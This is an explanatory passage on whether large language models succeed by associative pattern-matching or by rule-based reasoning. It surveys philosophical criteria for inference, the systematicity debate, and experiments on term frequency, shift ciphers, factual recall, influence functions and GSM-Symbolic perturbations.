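# Whether language models succeed by associative pattern-matching or by deductive and systematic reasoning

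## What is being disputed, and what each side predicts

Large language models are computer systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They solve many problems that people solve by reasoning, such as proving theorems and answering logic puzzles, and researchers dispute how they do it. One view is that the models succeed by association, giving the kind of answer that went with similar questions in the text they have processed, which is so extensive that nearly any question resembles something in it. The other view is that they have also learned procedures that work the same way whatever the question is about, as the rules of arithmetic do.

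The two views predict the same answer to most everyday questions, so a right answer is rarely evidence for one over the other. The difference matters most in unfamiliar cases, where a rule still works but an association may not. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes the practical stakes as what people can trust AI to do and how closely they need to supervise it.

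### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a set of simple numerical units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. To produce a longer passage, the model adds a token to the end of the text and runs again on the result.

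The probabilities come from training. Developers first run the model over a pretraining corpus, often trillions of words of text and code, and gradually adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

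The strongest systems are reasoning models, which go through one more training stage where they learn to write a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate text, before the final answer. Each new token can draw on everything already written, so a reasoning model can work through problems with many dependent steps that a single pass through the network cannot solve. The chain often reads like a person thinking aloud, but this is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the chain's logical validity had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and others in which models did better after training on nonsensical chains.

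Training a language model to predict tokens does not rule out its reasoning. The training objective shaped the network, but it does not describe how the finished network gets its predictions right, and predicting the last line of a proof might well require working out the proof. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing more than that, and so cannot be reasoning.

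Language models memorise some passages word for word, but they aren't giant tables of stored answers either, because their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in the training corpus. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early and small model, had a syntactic structure that no training sentence shared.

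So serious sceptics accept that the models can handle new inputs, but say they do it by interpolation, which works on inputs close to the training examples and fails on inputs far from them. Much of the dispute is therefore about out-of-distribution tasks, whose inputs differ in kind from those the model trained on.

### Association and rule application

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Nicholas Shea describes the contrast in terms of two kinds of computational step. He takes a good step to be faithful to content, meaning that if its inputs are true, its output is true or at least likely to be. A *content-specific* step is faithful only because of the particular contents of its input and output. For example, a network that labels photographs maps one range of images to "train" and another to "cherry", and you can't infer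 from how it handles trains how it should handle cherries. A *non-content-specific* step applies the same procedure to every input, and the procedure is correct whatever the input is.

Millière and Buckner illustrate the contrast with two completions. A model that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" has a disposition tied to those words, which doesn't help it continue "Boredom killed the". Modus ponens, the rule that one may conclude Q from P and "if P then Q", works as well for "if the dax hums, the blicket glows" as it does for rain and wet streets.

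*Association* means producing an output because similar inputs were followed by similar outputs in training, so success depends on the particular content. *Rule application* means carrying out a procedure that works the same way whatever the content.

Rule application does not require algebra-style variables. In Shea's example, "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies," every term stands for something definite, but the same step would work for any terms in the same places. Shea's distinction also holds only at the level where patterns of activity stand for things such as trains or sparrows. At the level of individual units, every network follows uniform rules of multiplication and addition, so the remark that a language model is "just matrix multiplication" supports neither side.

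Association is quick to run but takes a lot of training, because a purely associative system needs a trained response for each region of possible inputs. Longer problems require even more. If a problem has ten steps and each step can take ten values, there are ten billion possible sequences, too many for a stock of trained responses to cover, but a rule that handles one step at a time can cover them all. Shea thinks human concepts take part in both kinds of computation, and that this mixture, rather than rules alone, is a large part of what makes human thought powerful. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about modern networks, which perform both kinds of computation and have nothing in their architecture that strictly separates the two.

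### How much does reasoning require?

Whether rule application amounts to *reasoning* depends on what the word means, and philosophers set the bar at very different heights.

Cameron Buckner defines inference broadly enough to include animals without language. Lions normally leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a skull, but lions in one reserve have reportedly learned that a giraffe can get stuck in a sandy river bed, which makes it feasible prey. On Buckner's account, such flexible judgement can count as inference even if it relies on similarity and mental maps rather than sentences or formal logic. Millière and Buckner write that a language model would qualify only if its internal steps were guided by generalisable procedures sensitive to structure, rather than by memorised pairs of input and output. Newen and Sreckovic's *Rethinking Inference* also drops the requirements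 of language and explicit rule-following, and treats inference as having several dimensions.

A good deal stricter is the *bare inferential transition*, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define in *Inferential Transitions*. A step from state A to state B qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B have a sentence-like format. A sentence has a right way of coming apart into words and phrases, whereas any scrap of a picture of a banana is still a picture of something.
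2. The system's architecture contains a rule that A triggers, and B satisfies, because of how their parts are arranged. Apart from logical words such as "if", what the parts are about plays no role.
3. No other factor intervenes to produce the step.

The second condition excludes some rule-following as well as association. A machine wired to go from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows a rule, but the rule is about rain, so it isn't a logical one and the step isn't an inference in this sense.

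Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe how to tell inference from association by experiment. Inferences respond to evidence. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that the yellow ones were an elaborate prank, stops inferring "yellow" from "banana". A mere association would persist, fading only after the two things repeatedly appeared separately. They also cite a study of unconscious inference in people. Subjects read "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then p flashed up for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice. The flash made q easier to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process, although the conditional had mentioned both. This one-way effect fits modus ponens, whereas an association between p and q should work in both directions. For a language model, a rough equivalent of the banana test is to state a new fact or rule in the prompt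 and see whether the answers follow it without retraining.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian sets the most demanding standard for reasoning. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2014) discusses conscious and voluntary reasoning with beliefs. His example is waking up, recalling that it rained, concluding that the streets are wet and choosing shoes accordingly. Under his *taking condition*, a thinker infers only if he takes his premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that this condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily credit to inference. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, outlines a less reflective kind of taking, drawing partly on empirical research on reasoning.

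Experiments can test some of these standards but not others. Shea's distinction is the easiest to test, by changing what a problem is about while keeping its form and checking whether accuracy changes. Buckner's lower bound requires the same sort of evidence. Bare inferential transitions can be tested only partly, because a model's answers don't show whether its internal states have a sentence-like format. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also allow that a mind may contain a rule that describes only a small percentage of the steps it takes, with errors accounting for the rest, so a poor score alone cannot refute the claim that a model has such a rule.

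The experiments cannot test Boghossian's version of the taking condition. If language models have no beliefs, they fail it however well they perform, and no test of accuracy shows whether they have beliefs. The experiments are therefore best read as tests of Shea's distinction, whatever term the papers use.

### The argument from systematicity

The dispute is decades older than language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the mind could not work as a neural network, or what researchers then called a connectionist model. Their argument relies on *systematicity*, which means that a system able to handle some combinations of known parts can also handle the other combinations of those parts. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". But a tourist can memorise a sentence about a cat on a mat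 from a phrase book and still be unable to say anything else about cats or mats.

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl and yet be unable to think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
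4. Connectionist representations have no such parts, and what follows what in a connectionist network depends on the statistics of its experience.
5. So the mind is not, at the level of thinking, a connectionist network. If some network did turn out to be systematic, it would merely be implementing a symbol-processing machine, much as a chip implements a program.

Today's scepticism about language models grew out of premise 4. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could learn to go from "A and B" to "A", but objected that it would do so because the two had appeared together in training rather than, as it should, because of the form of "A and B".

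Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, denied that premise. They argued that structure could not be the real point of disagreement, because connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks. More such models followed, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observed that it had generally been unclear whether they met the challenge of explaining systematicity without merely implementing a symbol machine. Other critics disputed premise 1, arguing that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed.

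Later results partly supported each side. Griffiths and colleagues report that new architectures alone did not fix the problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. A different style of training helped. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long series of small, randomly generated languages, so that it had to work out each language's rules from a few examples. It matched human accuracy on new instructions and made human-like mistakes. Millière and Buckner recount that critics then showed it failed on trivial variations and on more repetitions than its training had contained.

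How damaging that is depends on the standard of comparison. The network falls short of an ideal symbol machine, whose systematicity is guaranteed, but looks much better next to people, who also make mistakes. The debate about language models has inherited this ambiguity.

### Who holds what today

Critics such as Emily Bender and Subbarao Kambhampati attribute the models' successes largely to memorisation and shallow pattern-matching, and other critics say something similar about multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Their best evidence is that the models are brittle. A model that solves hard mathematics can get a reworded version of the old trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers wrong. A team at Apple described the reasoning of such models as an "illusion of thinking" and reported "complete accuracy collapse" under some conditions. Quanta Magazine's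 *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) presents that finding alongside gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved in May 2026. Both kinds of evidence are real, so an adequate account has to explain the failures as well as the successes.

Griffiths and colleagues read the record more favourably. They argue that, by the standards psychologists apply to people, modern networks are comparable to people in combining ideas and producing novelty, abilities that once seemed to require symbols. They concede that a gap remains, since changes in spelling or capitalisation can still alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They do not claim that the networks contain a symbol system. In their view, logic and grammar describe the problems a network has learned to solve, while its inner workings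 only approximate those systems. They expect those workings to fall somewhere between a straightforward implementation of symbols and something that makes symbols unnecessary.

That is a spectrum view, and other researchers hold similar ones. Some apply the idea task by task, so the same model may rely on recall for one problem and on a rule for the next. Millière and Buckner conclude that networks of this type can meet a naturalistic standard for reasoning "in principle, if not in practice". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that current measurements can answer the question. Quanta Magazine reports that she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and wants to borrow methods that psychologists developed to study babies and animals.

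### What each hypothesis predicts

The two pure hypotheses make different predictions when an experimenter changes one feature of a problem, such as its content, rules or domain, and holds the rest fixed. A *content effect* is a change in accuracy caused by changing what a problem is about while keeping its logical form the same. A *counterfactual task* is a familiar task with one of its usual rules changed. For example, 27 + 15 is 42 in ordinary arithmetic but 43 in base 9. A *rare domain* is a subject or notation that seldom appears in the pretraining corpus.

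| What varies | Association predicts | Rule application predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the material in the corpus | Accuracy rises and falls with frequency, even at equal difficulty | Accuracy stays level |
| Content, with the logical form fixed | Better results on familiar or believable content | Equal results, even with invented words |
| The rule, with the wording kept familiar | Answers slide back to the usual rule | Answers follow the new rule once the prompt states it |
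| Length of the problem | Sharp failure beyond the lengths common in training | Gradual decline at most, as small slips add up |
| Domain | Poor results in rare domains, with habits carried over from common ones | Good results once the model has the domain's rules |

The row on length needs careful reading, because a system that applies a rule can still slip. If it has a 1% chance of error at each step and cannot correct its errors, it finishes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. A drop in accuracy on longer problems is therefore weak evidence about which side is right. The shape of the drop is more informative, and so is whether it begins just past the longest training examples.

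A system that uses both association and reasoning should succeed on new material but still show the associative effects to a smaller degree. Almost nobody argues that models rely purely on one or the other for every task, so the size of an effect usually matters more than whether it exists.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, a system's underlying ability, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The table above is about competence, but every experiment measures performance, and each is an imperfect guide to the other.

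A model may succeed on a test because the test resembles its training data in a way nobody noticed. The most obvious case is *contamination*, where the training data contains the test questions or their answers. Near-copies cause the same problem and are harder to find. Plausible chess moves are less impressive from a model whose training data included thousands of recorded games. A test may also contain a superficial cue that correlates with the right answer. Mitchell's cautionary example is a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. A determined sceptic can always find some way in which a new problem resembles an old one, so the association hypothesis is testable only if its defenders say beforehand which similarities count.

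Failures, in turn, can make a model seem worse at reasoning than it is. A multimodal model may misread a diagram and then reason correctly from the wrong picture. A long problem may overload a model's working memory, or the full answer may be longer than the model can write. Sometimes the test is flawed. Millière and Buckner describe benchmarks on which standard networks failed almost completely at sentence structures absent from their training. Later researchers traced much of this failure to quirks in how the answers were written, and the networks improved significantly after changes to the training data removed those quirks without altering the meanings.

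Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a mistake as a performance error if another system interrupts the one that holds the rule, or if the cause lies at a lower level, as with brain damage. By that definition, a model that gets a syllogism wrong because a stored fact interfered might still have the rule. This is a fair point about people, who show content effects too, but the definition can be used to excuse any mistake.

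Fodor and Pylyshyn had a good answer to that worry when they were defending human competence. People handle complicated sentences better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they were limited by memory, not by their knowledge of the language. The same check works on a language model. If the model answers correctly once it has more room to write, the output limit caused the errors, but if it does so only when the wording or content is familiar, association is the better explanation.

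## Whether accuracy follows how common the material is in training data

A model that multiplies by applying a rule should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, even if its pretraining corpus contains 24 far more often than 23. When the corpus is public, researchers can test this by counting how often each term occurs, then comparing the model's accuracy on common and rare terms while keeping the operation the same. The best-known tests use numbers, words and simple ciphers, but researchers have also graded chess positions by familiarity and counted visual concepts in image captions.

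### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three small models whose developers had published the training corpus. The largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion weights. After a few solved examples, each model had to answer questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The researchers ranked the first numbers in these questions by how often they occurred in the corpus and calculated a performance gap:

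gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for common numbers than for rare ones. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training corpus. The multiplication gap grew to 89.9 points when frequency meant how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer, as one would expect if GPT-J was partly reproducing products from its training data.

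Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero. Given eight examples, GPT-J did this correctly 99.6% of the time and was as accurate with rare numbers as with common ones, even though it showed a huge frequency effect on another task.

These models are now obsolete, so their results are of historical interest, but the weakness of the test still matters. The numbers that appear most often in text tend to be small or round ones such as 2, 10 and 20, which are also the easiest to multiply by, so a system that follows the rule but sometimes makes mistakes would do better on them too. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that they may not have eliminated every confounder. They suggest that equal accuracy on common and rare numbers may be necessary for a claim of reasoning but would not be enough to establish it.

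### Ciphers with common and rare shifts

Shift ciphers separate frequency from difficulty much better. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "how" into "ipx". To decode the text, you count back by the same number. The procedure is the same for all 25 shifts, but people use some far more than others. Online forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and explanations of ciphers often start with a shift of 1.

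In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ordinary English sentences encoded in each shift cipher, told them the shift and showed them a solved example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded fewer than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. The difficulty of the task cannot explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 1 or 3.

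GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent English. With a shift of 12, the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" came out as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Common task | Accuracy | Comparison task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
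| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | 80% | Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% |

The last row is a useful control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly for the first pair and hardly at all for the second, so reversing an order is not hard for it in general.

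One result fits this pattern less well, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the corpus the researchers searched. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the researchers used a public collection of web text as a stand-in, and the two may contain different proportions of forum posts and textbooks. The models also answered without a chain of thought. The researchers claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, and they leave open the possibility that a better prompt would let the models do both.

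### How a good guesser gets improbable answers wrong

Accuracy depended on how probable the hidden message was, as well as on the shift. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were probable English sentences and 13% of improbable ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" A person who knew the procedure would find the improbable sentences tedious to decode but no harder in principle.

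McCoy and colleagues explain this effect with Bayes' rule. A system trained to predict text looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate output fits the input. The second is the prior, which is how probable that output is before considering the input. Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the prior would be irrelevant if a neural network estimated the fit perfectly. But its estimate is rarely perfect, so some wrong candidates keep a small probability, and the prior can then change which candidate is most probable overall.

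Suppose the hidden word is STAZ, a nonsense word, and the model's imperfect reading of the cipher text points to it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Chance of this reading if the candidate is right | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAZ | 0.9 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000009 |
| STAY | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000002 |

The reading favours STAZ by 45 to 1, but STAY is a thousand times more common, so the combined odds favour STAY by about 22 to 1 and the model answers wrongly. If the hidden word had been STAY and the model had misread its last letter, the same prior would have corrected the error. With these priors, the model gets STAZ right only if it misreads STAY as STAZ less than about once in 1,100 times. A more reliable reading therefore reduces the effect of the prior, but the prior can still outweigh the reading if the correct answer is improbable enough.

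This makes the effect of the hidden message weaker evidence for association than it seems. A system could apply the decoding rule with occasional errors, weigh the result against what people usually write, and show the same pattern. The difference in accuracy between shifts is harder to explain that way, because the hidden sentences were equally ordinary for every shift.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured a related prior directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings give no evidence for one shift over another, yet all three models had clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, possibly because of Caesar's cipher. The experiment shows which shifts the models favour without evidence, but not how often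 that preference causes mistakes when they have evidence.

### What a chain of thought changes

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, writing down each step. GPT-4 had scored zero on most shifts without a chain of thought, and now averaged 32%. Its errors showed signs of three influences at once:

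- **The number of steps.** Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. Counting back 25 places gives the same letter as counting forward one, so the hardest shifts are in the middle. A system that carries out a procedure and sometimes slips would show this pattern, but a stock of memorised ciphers would not.
- **How common the shift is.** Accuracy jumped at 13, although that shift requires the most counting in either direction. Here frequency and difficulty pull in opposite directions, and frequency won.
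- **How probable the answer is.** With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70% of common words right but only 26% of nonsense words.

GPT-4's final answers evidently drew on something besides its written steps. With a shift of 13, it decoded 70 in 100 common words correctly, and 55 of those 70 answers followed steps with at least one wrong letter. With a shift of 4, it reached the right answer despite faulty steps 34 times in 100 on common words, but only once on nonsense words. GPT-4 also scored almost perfectly on the same problem with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic that decoding requires.

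Reasoning models narrow these gaps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the earlier tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. Either frequency no longer mattered or the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference, so the researchers made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list better in alphabetical than in reverse order. When the hidden messages were less probable, it decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12. Its accuracy on ciphers also still depended heavily on the message, rising from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

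Frequency also affected how many tokens o1-preview used before answering, even when accuracy was nearly the same. It got 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter acronyms right, but used far more tokens on the second kind.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper about writing better prompts, includes a cipher test covering all 25 shifts. With a plain step-by-step prompt, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2% of the words and GPT-4o 79.5%. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini decoded between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on how much reasoning effort the researchers allowed. Even if o3-mini was perfect on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, its best average of 98.4% means that it got about 98% on the other 22, so the large gap found in 2023 had disappeared.

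This result is hard to reconcile with a model that can only recall familiar ciphers. However, Chen and colleagues used only the most probable group of words, 25 for each shift, so their test cannot show whether improbable answers still lower accuracy. OpenAI also does not publish what it trains reasoning models on, and practice problems generated for that training could have made formerly rare shifts common in the data.

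### Facts, and a shared map from subject to answer

Facts provide a baseline for these experiments because no rule leads from "France" to "Paris", so a model has to have learned the connection. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B, an open model, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that contained both its subject and its answer. The logarithm of that frequency correlated with the chance of a correct answer at r = 0.93. The model also correctly recalled some facts that were rare in languages such as Catalan, mostly because the English versions were common, so knowledge had transferred between languages to a limited extent.

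Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for what frequency changes inside the network. A model represents "Miles Davis" as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", the network transforms that vector through many layers into another one, from which it predicts "trumpet". For some relations, a single simple formula approximates all that computation:

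o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector for the subject, and o is the vector from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and vector b are the same for every subject in the relation, so the formula that works for Miles Davis also works for Cat Stevens and the guitar. Researchers call such a relation linear. To test whether the formula captures what the network does, they use it to calculate an edit to the Miles Davis vector that should make the model answer "guitar". They record how often such edits succeed.

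Across 24 relations, such as countries and their largest cities, the edits succeeded more often when the subjects and answers appeared together more often in the corpus (r = 0.82). The edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made little difference how early in training the pairs reached the threshold.

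Models can also get facts right in ways other than the linear map. OLMo-7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only 21 times on average in the training data, and the edits worked only 44% of the time.

These results complicate the usual reading of a frequency effect, because a network has to learn its procedures from examples too. Accuracy can therefore rise with frequency whether the examples taught it answers or a method. With enough examples, the network developed one operation that worked for every subject in a relation, which is closer to a uniform procedure than to a list of separate associations. The operation still only reads out stored facts, since it can turn "France" into "Paris" only if the vector for France already carries information about Paris.

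### Word frequency

Counting terms after a model has been trained leaves open whether their frequency caused the difference in accuracy. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained their own models so that they could change the corpus. They measured the match between a corpus and a test by cross-entropy:

H = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of all the words in the test, and P(w) is its share of the corpus. The sum runs over every word in the test, and it is lower when the test's common words are also common in the corpus. Across ten benchmarks, models trained on corpora that matched the test more closely were generally more accurate.

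The researchers then selected documents to match the vocabulary of seven benchmarks, mostly about science and common sense, and trained each model on the same amount of text. In one of their two source corpora, accuracy on those benchmarks rose about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

This experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation in a finished model, but documents that share a test's vocabulary usually share its topics and style too, so word frequency may not be what helped. The models were also small, with at most 3.4 billion weights, and were not trained as chatbots or reasoners. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge or the ability to give a plausible continuation. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about how training data affects test scores than about whether models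 can deduce.

At least one study found no frequency effect where association would predict one. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to judge whether a verb is metaphorical, as "absorbed" is in "The committee absorbed the cost". They removed every training example that targeted any of 30 verbs and tested the model on those verbs. It scored 0.672 on them and 0.817 on verbs it had trained on, where random guessing scores about 0.5.

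The model's scores on the withheld verbs did not rise with their frequency in general text (ρ = −0.127, p = 0.504), while its scores on the trained verbs did (ρ = 0.420, p = 0.021). It did just as well on the withheld verbs when the researchers hid the verb, so it must have relied on the rest of the sentence.

That is generalisation to new words, but it doesn't show that a model is applying a rule, since it could be relying on associations with cues in the sentence. The frequency result is also weak, because thirty verbs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Verbs such as "go", "make" and "lose" are also all common, so there is little variation in frequency that could reveal an effect.

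### Tracing answers back to training documents

Frequency counts cannot show whether training documents gave a model the answer or taught it the method. Influence functions address that question more directly. They estimate how the probability of a particular output would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. Actually retraining a large model for each of millions of documents would be far too expensive, so the method uses calculus on the finished model:

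influence of document d ≈ ∇log P(answer | question)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log P(d)

Each gradient, written ∇, gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to make a text more probable. The matrix H describes how sharply the training error curves around the finished weights, and researchers use its inverse to estimate how the weights would change if training gave a document more emphasis. The document has positive influence if that change makes the answer more probable and negative influence if it makes the answer less probable. H is too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it.

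Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 questions that required a calculation, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For every question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answer.

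Each factual question depended on a largely separate set of documents, but a document that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different. This is what one would expect if the model had learned a method from the document, because a document that only contained the answer to one question would not help with the others.

The documents' contents support the same reading. The researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but 7.4% of the calculations. For the larger model, the figures were 37% and zero. The influential documents for calculations often showed how to solve that type of problem, with a formula or computer code. The models also depended less on any individual document when calculating than when recalling facts.

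This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn a general method from its pretraining corpus, though only for simple school mathematics. It also shows why more frequent examples could improve accuracy without supplying any answers. The 5 million documents were a small sample of the corpus, so influential documents containing the answers could lie outside it, although the sample did contain many of the factual answers. Finding that problems share influential documents also doesn't establish how exact the learned method is. A model could learn a reliable procedure for slopes from such documents, or one that works only for the kinds of numbers that usually appear in them.

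## Same rule, different content

Researchers can test how general a learned method is by changing a problem's names, numbers, subject or answer format while keeping the way to solve it the same. A general rule should still work after these changes, but it is hard to change only the content. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and an added sentence can change how a sensible reader interprets the question.

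### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of over 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions, but nobody knew how much contamination had inflated that score. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 new versions of each.

One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. With variables in place of the numbers, the solution is

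cost = p × t + q × (m − t)

where p is the first price per minute, t is how many minutes it lasts, q is the later price and m is the length of the call. The researchers also made harder versions by adding clauses. The new numbers in the second row below are invented.

| Version | Phone-call question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0.60 for 10 minutes, then $0.50, for a 60-minute call | $31 |
| New numbers | $0.80 for 20 minutes, then $0.40, for a 45-minute call | $26 |
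| One extra clause | As the basic version, but the price drops to $0.30 after 25 minutes | $24 |
| Two extra clauses | Also 25% off any bill above $10 | $18 |

Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and the much weaker Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

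The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the 25 models. Each prompt began with eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their working.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
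| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitated solution steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered the models' performance more than changing the names did.

The drops in the second column are small, and o1-mini's score rose. For a model that is right 85% of the time, one standard error on 100 questions is about 3.6 points (somewhat less when the comparison is with versions of the same questions), so Phi-3-mini's loss of 4.3 points could easily be luck. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the test on 20 of the open models and fitted this equation to each one's answers:

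log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u(template)

"Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The term u gives each template its own difficulty, so that a few hard templates are not mistaken for a general effect. The term b measures the effect of the rewriting, and it differed significantly from zero in only 8 of the 20 models.

The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Długosz and colleagues scored each question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so a question containing 10 and 1,000 scores 1 + 3 = 4. After they controlled for this score, the effect of rewriting remained significant in only four of the eight models.

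This removes most of the support for a general claim about language models. A small drop is still possible, because 100 original questions are too few to detect one. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under a test that also treats the original questions as a sample, but they dispute that this is the right test.

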